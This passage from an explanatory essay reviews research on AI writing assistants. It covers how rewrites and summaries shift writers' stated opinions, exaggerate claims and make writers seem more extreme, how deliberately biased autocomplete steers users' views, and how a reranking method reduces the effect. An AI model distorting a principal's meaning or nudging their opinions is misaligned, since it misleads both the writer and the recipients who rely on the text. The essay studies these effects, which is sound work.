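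An edit can also distort a single essay in ways that averages don't show. One student wrote that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help", and kept the sentence when revising. In its "minimal" edit, GPT-5 mini changed this to "self-driving cars present serious trade-offs." This is the same distortion as turning Owen's refusal into concerns. In its grammar edit, the model said only that the cars would likely be a hindrance in the near term, and added a call for continued testing that the student hadn't made.

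Another student described how a roommate's friends had swerved into a tree on a slippery road. The student was wary of self-driving cars and wouldn't buy one. GPT-5 mini's revision added support for developing the technology. It also added "at this time" to the student's refusal to buy a self-driving car, the same phrase that weakened Ruth's refusal. The revision attributed the crash partly to "impaired driving judgment", which the student hadn't said of these friends. In their own second draft, the student instead argued that society shouldn't popularise self-driving cars.

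Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models frequently changed conclusions and that the essays drifted towards support for self-driving cars. They give examples but no count, so it is clear that such changes happen but not how often.

### Did the meaning change, or only the style?

On Abdulhai and colleagues' plots, the writers' own revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in roughly the same direction. The researchers read this as a change of meaning. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, used one of the same embedding models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He gave 300 personal stories to three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cosine similarity between a story and its rewrite averaged 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, and he took this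 as confirmation that the models had mainly changed the form. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, likewise found across more than 880,000 texts that models keep the core content while making styles more alike.

Embeddings can't settle the disagreement. A model that makes every essay more formal may move all their embeddings in one direction without changing anyone's opinion. Replacing "hindrance" with "trade-offs" may hardly move an essay's embedding, just as "at this time" would hardly move that of Ruth's email. An edit can preserve the "core content" but lose the one sentence a reader would act on.

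Van Nuenen also counted features closer to meaning. Words that give reasons, such as "because" and "therefore", were rarer in the rewrites, while abstract nouns and phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back", were more common. People who had described events as they lived them now seemed to have already made sense of them. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the stylistic changes by about a third overall, but the rewrites still gave fewer reasons and added more hindsight.

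Stronger models didn't necessarily make smaller changes. GPT-5.4 changed the stories least, by an average of 0.60 standard deviations across 13 measures of style, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed them most, by 1.45. Changes in style can matter even when an edit preserves the writer's opinion, because they affect how readers see the writer. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) measured this effect directly.

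A better test of meaning is to measure the opinion a text expresses. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, told nine models to improve or draft social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. LinkedIn offered a similar writing tool for more than two years. The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using classifiers that compare its embedding with those of human texts on either side. They measured the change in opinion by subtracting the original's score from the edited version's.

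Google's Gemma 3 12B moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". The other models mostly showed similar patterns. The researchers removed posts whose stance had flipped from the main analysis because they thought few users would publish them, so the remaining shifts are ones a user might well accept. Christian Daily International's *AI editing tools could shift public opinion by quietly rewriting users' words*, which draws on a Guardian report, gives an example of a flipped stance from Alibaba's Qwen. The user had written that Jesus "wasn't real", and Qwen's version said that he was.

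A real shift in opinion seems a likelier explanation for this result than a change in style. If the models had only made the posts more forceful, posts against gun control would have moved further against it, but on average both sides moved the same way. The classifiers rely on embeddings, so they could still score a formal rewrite as support if a cause's supporters happen to write more formally than its opponents. But when the researchers put conservative viewpoints in the models' instructions, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed, which suggests that the scores respond to content.

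Eight of the nine models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and several were small. The ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A model's stated opinion only roughly predicts how it will edit. The correlation was 0.41, and the models expressed favourable views of atheism but tended to edit against it.

### Summaries and repeated rewriting

Agents also shorten what people write, and a summary can make a claim stronger than the original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for overgeneralisation, such as changing "the drug reduced pain in these patients" to "the drug reduces pain". Most of the models broadened the results even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73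 per cent of cases. These models are now old, so the rates may no longer hold, but newer models in the study tended to do worse than earlier ones.

Models can make a writer's claims more cautious or less cautious. They removed the student's firm judgement that self-driving cars are a hindrance, and they also removed the words that limited the scientists' claims. A user who tells an agent to hedge less might correct the first distortion and worsen the second.

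Small losses can add up when text passes through several models. For example, Owen's agent might draft an email, Helen's agent might summarise it, and a third system might turn the summary into a slide. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the word "twice", the word has a 73 per cent chance of remaining after three steps and a 35 per cent chance after ten. These figures are hypothetical and assume that no model puts the word back.

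*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested such chains, mainly with translation, feeding each output into the next step. The text became more distorted as the chain went on. Restricting the prompt helped, as did lowering the temperature, which makes a model's word choice less random. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest lowering the temperature for summaries. A lower temperature may do little for an ordinary rewrite, because van Nuenen found nearly the same pattern of stylistic changes at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.

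### When the assistant changes the writer's mind

All these comparisons treat the writer's opinion as fixed. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers to a survey afterwards.

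Mor Naaman, one of the paper's authors, and his colleagues published further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, biased autocomplete suggestions could nudge people's views even when people ignored the suggestions. An aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, says that about 2,500 people took part and that their views moved by roughly half a point on a five-point scale. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it made little difference.

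The researchers biased these assistants on purpose, so the experiments show that people can be swayed, not that an ordinary assistant sways them. But ordinary models do lean when they edit, as Tsirtsis and colleagues found, and those researchers also modelled what could happen if a whole social network used one. In their model, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and what their neighbours appear to think:

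new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × neighbours' average opinion after AI editing

The weight λ measures the person's stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI pulls every opinion x towards a fixed point ν, so readers see mx + (1 − m)ν. The edit is lighter when m is closer to 1.

Suppose that everyone's opinion starts at 0.50, with λ = 0.2, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. The first edit moves a post from 0.50 to 0.53. Readers take 0.53 as the writer's view and adjust their own, the AI edits their next posts, and the cycle repeats. Opinions eventually settle at about 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large as the first edit's. By then each edit moves a post by only about 0.02, even though the writers' own opinions have moved by about 0.09. Real people may not adjust their opinions this mechanically.

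This makes it harder to say which intent a text should match. Suppose Owen skips the note and starts typing to Helen himself, meaning to refuse the June date. Autocomplete suggests "I think we could make June work if". He deletes it, but the idea stays with him, and he offers a smaller release in June. He would endorse every word, and Helen would draw the conclusions he now wants her to. The email passes both of the earlier tests, because both depend on what Owen thinks after the assistant has influenced him.

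It isn't obviously right to hold Owen to his first intention either, because people often change their minds while writing, and some write to find out what they think. The student who was wary of self-driving cars in one draft argued against them in the next after getting an expert's feedback, and nobody would call the second draft unfaithful. If the assistant had told Owen that the extra three weeks were for a feature no hotel had ordered, and he had relented, the email should have given his new view.

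A sensible rule is for the agent to follow the writer's latest intent if he can say what changed his mind, and otherwise to ask him about his earlier intent before sending. The agent can only do this if it knows what he thought before it suggested anything. Owen's note to his agent records this, but autocomplete usually has no such record. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes the classical account of writing, in which a writer first generates ideas and then puts them into language. A suggestion that appears after three words can supply the idea as well as the wording.

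Sometimes a writer is still forming her view when an AI edits her draft. *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) discusses a writer who makes a claim about what caused something she observed, although her evidence doesn't yet support it. A model removes the causal claim and keeps the observation as a premise for her next step. The passage now works and she can move on, but she had kept going back to her source reports because of that claim. The edit doesn't contradict a view she already held, but it may stop her from finishing the one she was forming. The paper acknowledges that a teacher could suggest the same correction, but a teacher who instead wrote "how do you know?" in the margin would leave her to answer the question herself.

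## Does the principal's approval keep the text faithful?

The obvious protection against these distortions is to let people read a draft before it goes out. If Owen sees "I have some concerns about the June date" and disagrees, he can change it. If he sends it unchanged, it seems fair to call the wording his.

The principal's approval keeps the text faithful only if he notices what the AI changed, minds it and undoes it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do so in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, which reports five experiments with 2,939 writers and almost 20,000 readers. The writers recorded their opinions before seeing any AI text, so the researchers knew what each person thought. Abdulhai and colleagues had no such record for the essays on money in their study.

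### Most writers changed nothing

In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their views on three political propositions, such as whether the country should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced a paragraph on the participant's behalf, using only one of these three inputs. A model given the participant's paragraph had to rewrite or improve it without changing its length.

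The researchers told the writers to edit the AI paragraph "until you feel that it reflects your opinion". Writers edited it in only 23 per cent of cases. The edits were so rare and so small that the researchers dropped the planned measure of how much writers changed the text from their main analysis, and recorded only whether they had changed anything. Asked which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, writers preferred the AI text, including any edits, to their own in 63 per cent of cases.

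Röttger and colleagues also showed the paragraphs to 10,017 other people, who didn't know who had written them or that AI was involved. Each reader rated ten paragraphs on 29 attributes, covering the writer's political opinion, personality, emotions and background as well as the quality of the writing. About ten readers rated each paragraph.

The researchers use "distortion" for any difference between how readers saw a writer with AI help and how they saw the same writer without it. This is broader than the earlier definition because it includes changes the writer would welcome.

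Readers found writers more opinionated when AI had helped them write. On average, the writers' apparent stance was 4.5 points further from neutral. They also seemed more confident, knowledgeable and optimistic, and readers were more likely to think they were white, well educated and well off. The results held when the researchers left the writers' edits out of the analysis, so the edits can't have done much to correct these impressions.

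The shift in extremity was greatest when the model worked from bullet points, even though a bare number gives it far less information. This is probably because the number shows how strongly someone feels. Suppose a woman who is mildly in favour of a sugar tax gives two reasons, that children would have better teeth and that the health service needs the money. The model then has two arguments for the tax, none against, and no sign that she marked only 60 out of 100. It will probably write a paragraph that sounds like someone who campaigns for sugar taxes. Owen and Ruth also gave their agents short notes, so the bullet-point condition is the closest to their situation.

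The researchers also asked the writers which of these changes they would accept. Writers were happiest for AI to make their writing seem clearer and more relevant. They least wanted it to make them seem more extreme or less open to changing their minds. According to figures the researchers used later in the project, about 69 per cent objected to seeming more extreme and about 45 per cent to seeming more moderate.

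So most writers objected to the change in principle but mostly let it through. They may not have noticed it, or they may have decided that the paragraph was worth keeping despite the change.

### Telling the writer, and telling the model

Writers still preferred the AI text after reading that it could make them look more extreme and less open-minded, which suggests that they hadn't chosen it just because they failed to notice these changes. Röttger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 669 new writers and showed most of them a pop-up message about what AI does to people's writing. One version mentioned the two changes that writers liked best, another the two they liked least, and a third all four. Writers who saw a message had to acknowledge it before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two paragraphs.

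A general warning is admittedly weak. The woman who mildly supports a sugar tax learns from it that AI text tends to sound extreme, but not which sentence in her paragraph does. She may read the paragraph over, find that she agrees with every argument, and conclude that the warning applies to other people.

The researchers next tried to correct the model instead of the writer, in a study with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. The AI wrote all its paragraphs from bullet points. In one condition, the researchers added 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining that AI assistance makes people seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that the model shouldn't distort the writer's stance. Any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

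The other condition, which they called reranking, had the model write several paragraphs and chose the one that best matched the writer's own apparent stance. It relied on two reward models, which are models trained to predict how people will rate something. The procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 twice on reader ratings from the main study. One version learned to predict, from a finished paragraph, what stance readers would attribute to its writer. The other learned to predict, from bullet points alone, what stance readers would have attributed to the writer's own paragraph.
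2. When a writer submitted bullet points, the chatbot produced ten candidate paragraphs.
3. The first reward model estimated the apparent stance of each candidate, and the second estimated the target from the bullet points.
4. The software chose the candidate whose extremity was closest to the target's, with a heavier penalty for candidates that were too extreme.

On the 0 to 100 scale, where 50 is neutral, the calculation is:

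δ = |candidate's stance − 50| − |target stance − 50|

penalty = w × |δ|, where w is 0.688 if δ is positive and 0.448 otherwise

The weights reflect the shares of writers who had objected to seeming more extreme and more moderate. Suppose the second reward model predicts that the sugar-tax writer's own paragraph would have come across as a 70, which is 20 points from neutral. Four of the candidates might then compare like this:

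| Candidate's predicted stance | Distance from neutral | δ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 34 | +14 | 9.63 |
| 76 | 26 | +6 | 4.13 |
| 61 | 11 | −9 | 4.03 |
| 52 | 2 | −18 | 8.06 |

The software would choose the third candidate. The second is closer to the target, but it errs in the direction that writers dislike more.

Reranking cut the increase in extremity by 54.6 per cent, from 7.4 points to 3.4, which is a big improvement for a method that leaves the chatbot unchanged. It is less reliable for any one person, because the second reward model's predictions were off by an average of 9.28 points, more than the shift it was supposed to correct. Errors like these can cancel out over hundreds of paragraphs and still give a particular writer the wrong target. The formula also ignores which side a paragraph is on. A candidate at 30, arguing against the sugar tax, would get a perfect score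 because it is also 20 points from neutral. A model working from the writer's own reasons will rarely produce a paragraph on the wrong side, but an agent that used this method would need a separate check for it.

The writers preferred the AI paragraph outright in 58.9 per cent of cases without any intervention, but in 48.8 per cent with reranking.

Röttger and colleagues think this happened because reranking also removed changes that writers were glad to have. It reduced the boost to writers' apparent confidence by 27.3 per cent, clarity by 26.9 per cent and knowledge by 16.7 per cent. Writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28), and reranking removed more of the boost to the qualities that were more strongly correlated with extremity.

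This makes the second explanation, that writers accept extremity as part of a good paragraph, seem more plausible than the first. When a paragraph's confidence and extremity come from the same sentences, a writer can approve one and reject the other only by rewriting those sentences. Few writers did much rewriting, so they were mostly approving or rejecting the paragraph as a whole.

Writers approved less of the version that was more faithful to their stance, so a developer who chooses between models by asking users which draft they prefer will tend to choose the less faithful one. Röttger and colleagues expect developers to have little reason to train more faithful writing assistants unless someone finds a way around this trade-off between faithfulness and approval.

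### Readers respond well to it too

Readers don't counteract this. For the last two studies, Röttger and colleagues took pairs of paragraphs from the main study, one written alone and one written with AI from bullet points. They left out every pair in which the writer had preferred their own paragraph outright, so the writers had accepted the remaining AI texts. They then picked the 200 remaining pairs in which AI had changed readers' impressions most and the 200 in which it had changed them least.

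To measure trust, the researchers had 802 new readers play a game in which they saw a paragraph, received 20p and decided how much to give the paragraph's author. Readers believed the author would get three times that amount and could return some of it, so giving more meant trusting the author more. To measure persuasion, the researchers asked another 7,996 readers for their opinions before and after each paragraph. Some paragraphs were about coral reefs or lighthouses, to show how much opinions change when readers see nothing relevant.

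Where AI had changed readers' impressions most, readers trusted the AI-assisted writers more and moved further towards their opinions.

This result is easy to overinterpret. The researchers measured distortion by averaging the size of the changes across 20 attributes, including relevance and confidence, regardless of direction. A pair with high distortion may be one in which AI made a muddled paragraph clear, and people have good reasons to trust clear writing. The experiment also can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake, because the writers never made any decisions and the researchers paid every reader back at the same fixed rate.

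But the result does affect approval. If Owen's agent makes him sound more certain than he is, Owen likes the draft, and Helen finds it convincing, neither has any reason to complain.

Readers in the trust game thought the author had written the paragraph, and they might have been less generous had they known about the AI. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, told 261 participants about different levels of AI involvement in six kinds of communication. Disclosure generally made the author seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, especially in social and interpersonal writing. So a principal who approves a draft because it makes a good impression also risks the recipient finding out how it was made.

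The penalty may be small when the recipient mainly wants information. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee compared replies to patients. They preferred the AI drafts to doctors' replies whether or not they knew AI was involved, though knowing made them slightly less satisfied.

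### Vows, apologies and condolences

Baumler and colleagues studied writing in which people care much more about sounding like themselves than they would in a paragraph on vaccination policy. They offered participants eight kinds of text, including wedding vows, apologies and eulogies, and had each person choose six.

Participants planned each text by listing details, which they invented to protect their privacy. They then wrote two texts alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the details into a draft of about 150 words, and participants spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves. The analysis covers 81 people.

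Editing helped, as measured by cosine similarity between style embeddings. Where participants said personal style mattered most, editing raised a draft's similarity to their own unaided writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered its similarity to other model-written text from about 0.73 to 0.69. The drafts moved closer to the editor's own style than to other people's, so participants weren't just making them sound generally human.

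After editing, each participant's draft was still much closer to the model's style than to their own. It also resembled other participants' edited drafts more than their own unaided writing. Each person had added something individual, but they had all left in many of the same things.

One apology shows how good the editing could be. In the draft, the writer apologised to a friend, Jennifer, for shouting at her in a restaurant because "I felt you dismissed my worries about my job". The writer changed this to "I (wrongly) felt", switched to British spelling, and added that they regretted "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!" The letter's similarity to the writer's own style rose by 0.20, and an AI detector's rating changed from almost certainly machine-written to almost certainly human-written. The edits also improved the apology, because adding "(wrongly)" took back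 an accusation that the draft had left open.

Someone else edited a set of wedding vows, replacing "quick wit" with "love", "My love" with "My soon to be husband", and a few other phrases. The edits brought the vows no closer to the writer's own style, and the detector's score didn't change.

Participants seemed to look for the well-known signs of AI writing and miss the rest. They removed 23 per cent of the 254 em dashes in the drafts, and the edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts. But they rarely removed words such as "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding", which were common in the drafts and almost absent from what participants wrote alone. Each of these words appeared roughly 15 to 30 times in text they could edit, and they removed each one twice.

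Most software would treat some of the features that made a text personal as mistakes. One participant never put a space after a comma when writing alone. When they added two lines to a draft in the same way, including a typo, the draft's similarity to their own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. It fell to 0.70 when the researchers corrected the errors. An agent that made similar corrections before sending the text would undo a good part of that gain.

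### Who decides whether it sounds like you?

Participants rated their edited drafts about as representative of their personal style as the texts they had written alone. These ratings correlated only weakly with the measured similarity (0.244), which accounted for about 6 per cent of their variation. Willingness to use a text depended much more on how authentic it seemed to the participant, with a correlation of 0.774 between perceived authenticity and usability.

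When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 chose to edit AI drafts, 20 to write alone, and 3 to use the drafts unedited. Those who preferred to write alone cared more about the drafts being unoriginal than about the effort of fixing their style.

The participants may have been fooling themselves. People who have just spent several minutes improving a text are likely to feel that it is theirs. The researchers had also told participants that a bonus depended on keeping their style consistent throughout the study, although everyone was paid in full. The study left out anyone who never edited a draft, so it describes the people for whom reviewing a draft is most likely to work.

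But the measurement has problems too. When the researchers tested their embedding model on the unaided texts, it picked the right author from 81 candidates 45 per cent of the time. That is far better than the roughly 1 per cent expected from guessing, but the model was still wrong more often than not, which makes its results weak grounds for overruling people's own judgement of their drafts. It also had only two short samples of each person's writing, both for different occasions from the drafts. Someone who jokes in apologies may not joke in eulogies, and the embedding could rate their eulogy as less like them for that reason.

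Baumler is also wary of overruling people. In *When AI Writes for You, Can It Still Sound Like You?* (2026), an article from TRAILS, a research institute on trustworthy AI, Baumler warns researchers not to imply that "the model knows what you sound like better than you do".

A third opinion from people who know the writer would help. Helen has read Owen's emails for six years and would notice things that neither he nor an embedding would. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how such readers would react to the edited texts. Until someone asks these readers, the writer's judgement seems the better guide to whether a text is acceptable, and the embedding is more useful for finding passages the writer may want to look at again. If software highlighted "cozy nights on the couch" as typical of the model, the person writing the vows could decide whether it was also typical of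 them.

### What if the AI version is better?

Both studies use the person's unaided writing as the standard. One objection is that most people aren't good at writing. A paragraph written for a survey that sets a minimum length and asks for two more paragraphs may be vague, badly ordered or more timid than the person who wrote it. If that person then reads an AI version and thinks "yes, that's what I meant", the AI version may well be more faithful. On this view, the distortion that Röttger and colleagues measured is the difference between the AI text and a bad first attempt.

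This is partly right. If readers find the AI paragraph clearer, the person's own paragraph was probably less clear, and that was a fault in the writing rather than part of the person's opinion. The same could be true of confidence, since people often hedge in writing about things they are sure of. Owen's typed note to his agent, with its missing subject, conveyed his meaning less well than a good email would have.

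The objection doesn't explain the rest of the results, though. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves, and AI assistance made those impressions less accurate. If AI were mostly helping people express who they were and what they thought, the impressions should have been more accurate.

The impressions of income and education are also hard to explain away. A writer's income can't be inferred from two bullet points about vaccination, so when a model's paragraph based on them makes people seem richer on average, it isn't revealing a fact that their own writing had hidden.

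The writers' own reasons are also more mixed than the objection assumes. Of those who preferred the AI text, 52.1 per cent said that it reflected their opinion better, and some of them were surely right. The rest, nearly half, did not say so. They may have wanted to look good, which is a respectable reason to choose a paragraph but little evidence that it is accurate.

Even in the 52.1 per cent, reading the AI paragraph may have changed the writer's opinion, since the persuasion study found that paragraphs like these change people's minds. Someone mildly in favour of a sugar tax may read a good argument for it, become more enthusiastic, and then correctly report that the paragraph matches their opinion. Biased autocomplete produced this sort of change in experiments reported by Science News. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions had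 a stronger effect than reading the same kind of arguments, perhaps because people who accept a suggestion are partly writing the argument themselves. The AI paragraphs in Röttger and colleagues' study argued for the writer's own side, though, so the effect there may have been smaller.

On balance, the objection holds for clarity but not for extremity or apparent background. It can hold completely for an individual, because average accuracy can drop even if the AI paragraph was the better account of many people's views. The person's unaided text is still a useful record of their earlier view, but it shouldn't be treated as a perfect one.

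### When something depends on the text

What people wrote in these experiments had no consequences for anyone. Röttger and colleagues' writers gave opinions, to nobody in particular, on propositions that a computer had picked. Baumler and colleagues' participants apologised for things they hadn't done, in letters that no one would receive. Both teams say that people might behave differently if the text were real. Someone who will read their wedding vows aloud to guests will probably spend more than two minutes on them.

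Several American health systems have given clinicians AI drafts of replies to patients' messages, which they can send, edit or ignore. In the live trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians typically used between 12 and 20 per cent of the drafts. In one trial, they used only 2.6 per cent with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low uptake in real-world pilots, where nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. These clinicians accepted much less of the AI's text unchanged than did writers who left most paragraphs untouched.

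Higher stakes are one possible reason, but there are others. The drafts came from GPT-4, often without the relevant parts of the patient's record, so many were probably unusable whatever the doctor thought of the wording. Doctors can also answer plenty of messages in a line or two, which is quicker than reading a draft. In the trial with the 2.6 per cent figure, use of drafts was higher in a follow-up period, at 35.8 per cent, after nurses had joined. In examples from another trial, doctors rewrote the medical content of the drafts but kept the pleasantries, so the warmth of their replies came from the model.

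Doctors in a simulation often approved AI drafts that contained errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes how 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a planted error or a potentially harmful omission. The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal properly with the errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error in it. Three-quarters considered the drafts safe. The doctors knew that no patient was at risk, which may have made them careless, but they were also experts reviewing drafts in their own field.

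So the two main studies may underestimate how carefully people check a message that matters and overestimate how carefully they check everything else. Participants were paid to look at each draft and told to edit it until it was right. Someone who has an agent draft forty emails a day gets no such instruction, and will probably read the thirtieth with less care than a participant gives to a paragraph about vaccination.

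Röttger and colleagues studied only political opinions, people in the UK, and three models from 2025. Newer models may distort in other ways, although the three tested were fairly consistent with one another.

### What pressing send establishes

Approval makes the principal responsible for the text. Once Ruth has read and sent the email her agent wrote, she can't blame the agent for the phrase "at this time". Reading it first also lets her remove an offer of instalments.

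People approving a draft are reasonably good at catching errors in details they know and would look for. Baumler and colleagues' participants reported correcting facts in about 31 per cent of the drafts, even though they had invented and supplied the details themselves. One changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". Owen would probably notice if his agent wrote that the testers wanted five weeks.

Approval improves the odds of a faithful text only to the extent that people approve bad drafts less often than good ones. Suppose that 10 of every 100 drafts contain a factual error, and that a reviewer sends 40 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited (about the rate in the doctors' simulation) and 80 per cent of the sound ones. Then 4 faulty drafts and 72 sound ones go out unedited, so about 5 per cent of the unedited messages are wrong. Review is worth doing because it halves the error rate among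 these messages, but it doesn't guarantee that any one of them is accurate.

Approval can make matters slightly worse when a distortion flatters the principal. Suppose now that the 10 drafts have no factual errors but make the writer seem more extreme and more impressive than they are. If the reviewer slightly prefers these drafts and sends 85 per cent of them unedited, 8.5 distorted drafts go out with the 72 faithful ones. That is 10.6 per cent of the unedited messages, slightly more than before review. These percentages are invented, but Röttger and colleagues found a preference in the same direction: writers liked the reranked paragraphs less.

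## Why do models sound generic, and can they learn one person's voice?

In a study by Baumler and colleagues, people who edited AI-drafted vows and apologies cut some of the em dashes but left in "exploring" and "guiding", which the model had added by default. An agent that writes for Ruth or Owen has to avoid the same defaults to sound like either of them.

### How training narrows a model's writing

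During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in text written by millions of people. The resulting base model can continue a text in almost any style. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then use preference training, which rewards the kinds of answers that raters prefer.

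Researchers have mostly blamed preference training for the loss of variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to a typicality bias in the raters, who they think prefer familiar wording even when it is no better. Psychologists have long found that people like things more when they have seen them before and more readily believe statements that are easy to read.

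The researchers looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people had scored for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, and measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model gave to its words. Raters tended to give the more typical answer a higher helpfulness score. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no bias.

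Zhang and colleagues then worked out what such raters would do to a model. They assume that the reward in preference training is

reward = true quality + α × log p

where p is the base model's probability of giving that answer and α is the weight on typicality. The training also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength β. Among answers of equal quality, the model that scores best under these rules gives each one a probability proportional to

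p^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, so likely answers become more likely and unlikely ones less likely. Suppose a base model would open Ruth's refusal with "Thank you for getting in touch" 50 per cent of the time, "Sorry, no can do" 30 per cent of the time and a joke 20 per cent of the time, and that all three are equally good. If γ is 3, the cubes of these probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which become 78, 17 and 5 per cent when scaled to add up to 100.

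Zhang and colleagues measured the raters' bias but derived its effect on the model, and the measurement doesn't quite fit the formula. They measured typicality per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so nobody can use 0.57 in it to calculate how much variety a real model loses. Equally correct answers may also differ in quality. A typical answer may be easier to follow, in which case raters are right to prefer it.

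The timing also fits this explanation poorly. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training. The model from each stage wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The base model of the other family was then used to measure how surprising the stories were, meaning how little probability it gave to the words that came next. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2 per cent less surprising than its base model's, and Zephyr's were 24.9 per cent less surprising. After preference training, the figures were 7.0 and 24.0 per cent. In both families, the writing had become more predictable before preference training began.

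Preference training still had an effect. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how familiar the stories were to each family's own trained model, compared with its base model, and familiarity rose at both stages. Part of this rise is an artefact, because a model's own output is easy for it to predict. The rest suggests that preference training gives each family a house style that doesn't make its stories more predictable to an unrelated model.

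The example answers may matter as much as the raters. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 models through three parallel lines of training and reports that the same method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning doesn't inherently make output too uniform, and can bring a model closer to the right amount of variety whether it starts with too little or too much. If most of the example answers are polite, tidy and upbeat, a model that imitates them will be too. For commercial models this is conjecture, because their developers don't publish the data.

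### Do different models share one voice?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Artificial Hivemind* that people who used different companies' models would often still sound alike. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot users' queries and had more than 70 models each answer every request 50 times. They then used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

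Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a rough length and a level of formality. Using answers from Jiang and colleagues' own models, they looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and another that compared it to a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent were above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs passed 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. So models do repeat themselves, but much less dramatically than a comparison with answers to two unrelated requests suggests, since those have a similarity of only about 0.11. Jiang and colleagues' paper now describes that comparison as only a reference for the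 scale.

Jiang and colleagues' best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time, to which 25 models seemed to give only two answers, a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in answers from 43 models. A river appeared in 90 per cent of them and weaving in only 3 per cent, and the rest used many rarer images. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and Jiang and colleagues didn't ask any people for metaphors for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

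Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to a range of models. They found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, even after controlling for how the answers were structured. Because it includes a human comparison, this study is better evidence that models converge, though it concerns ideas more than voice.

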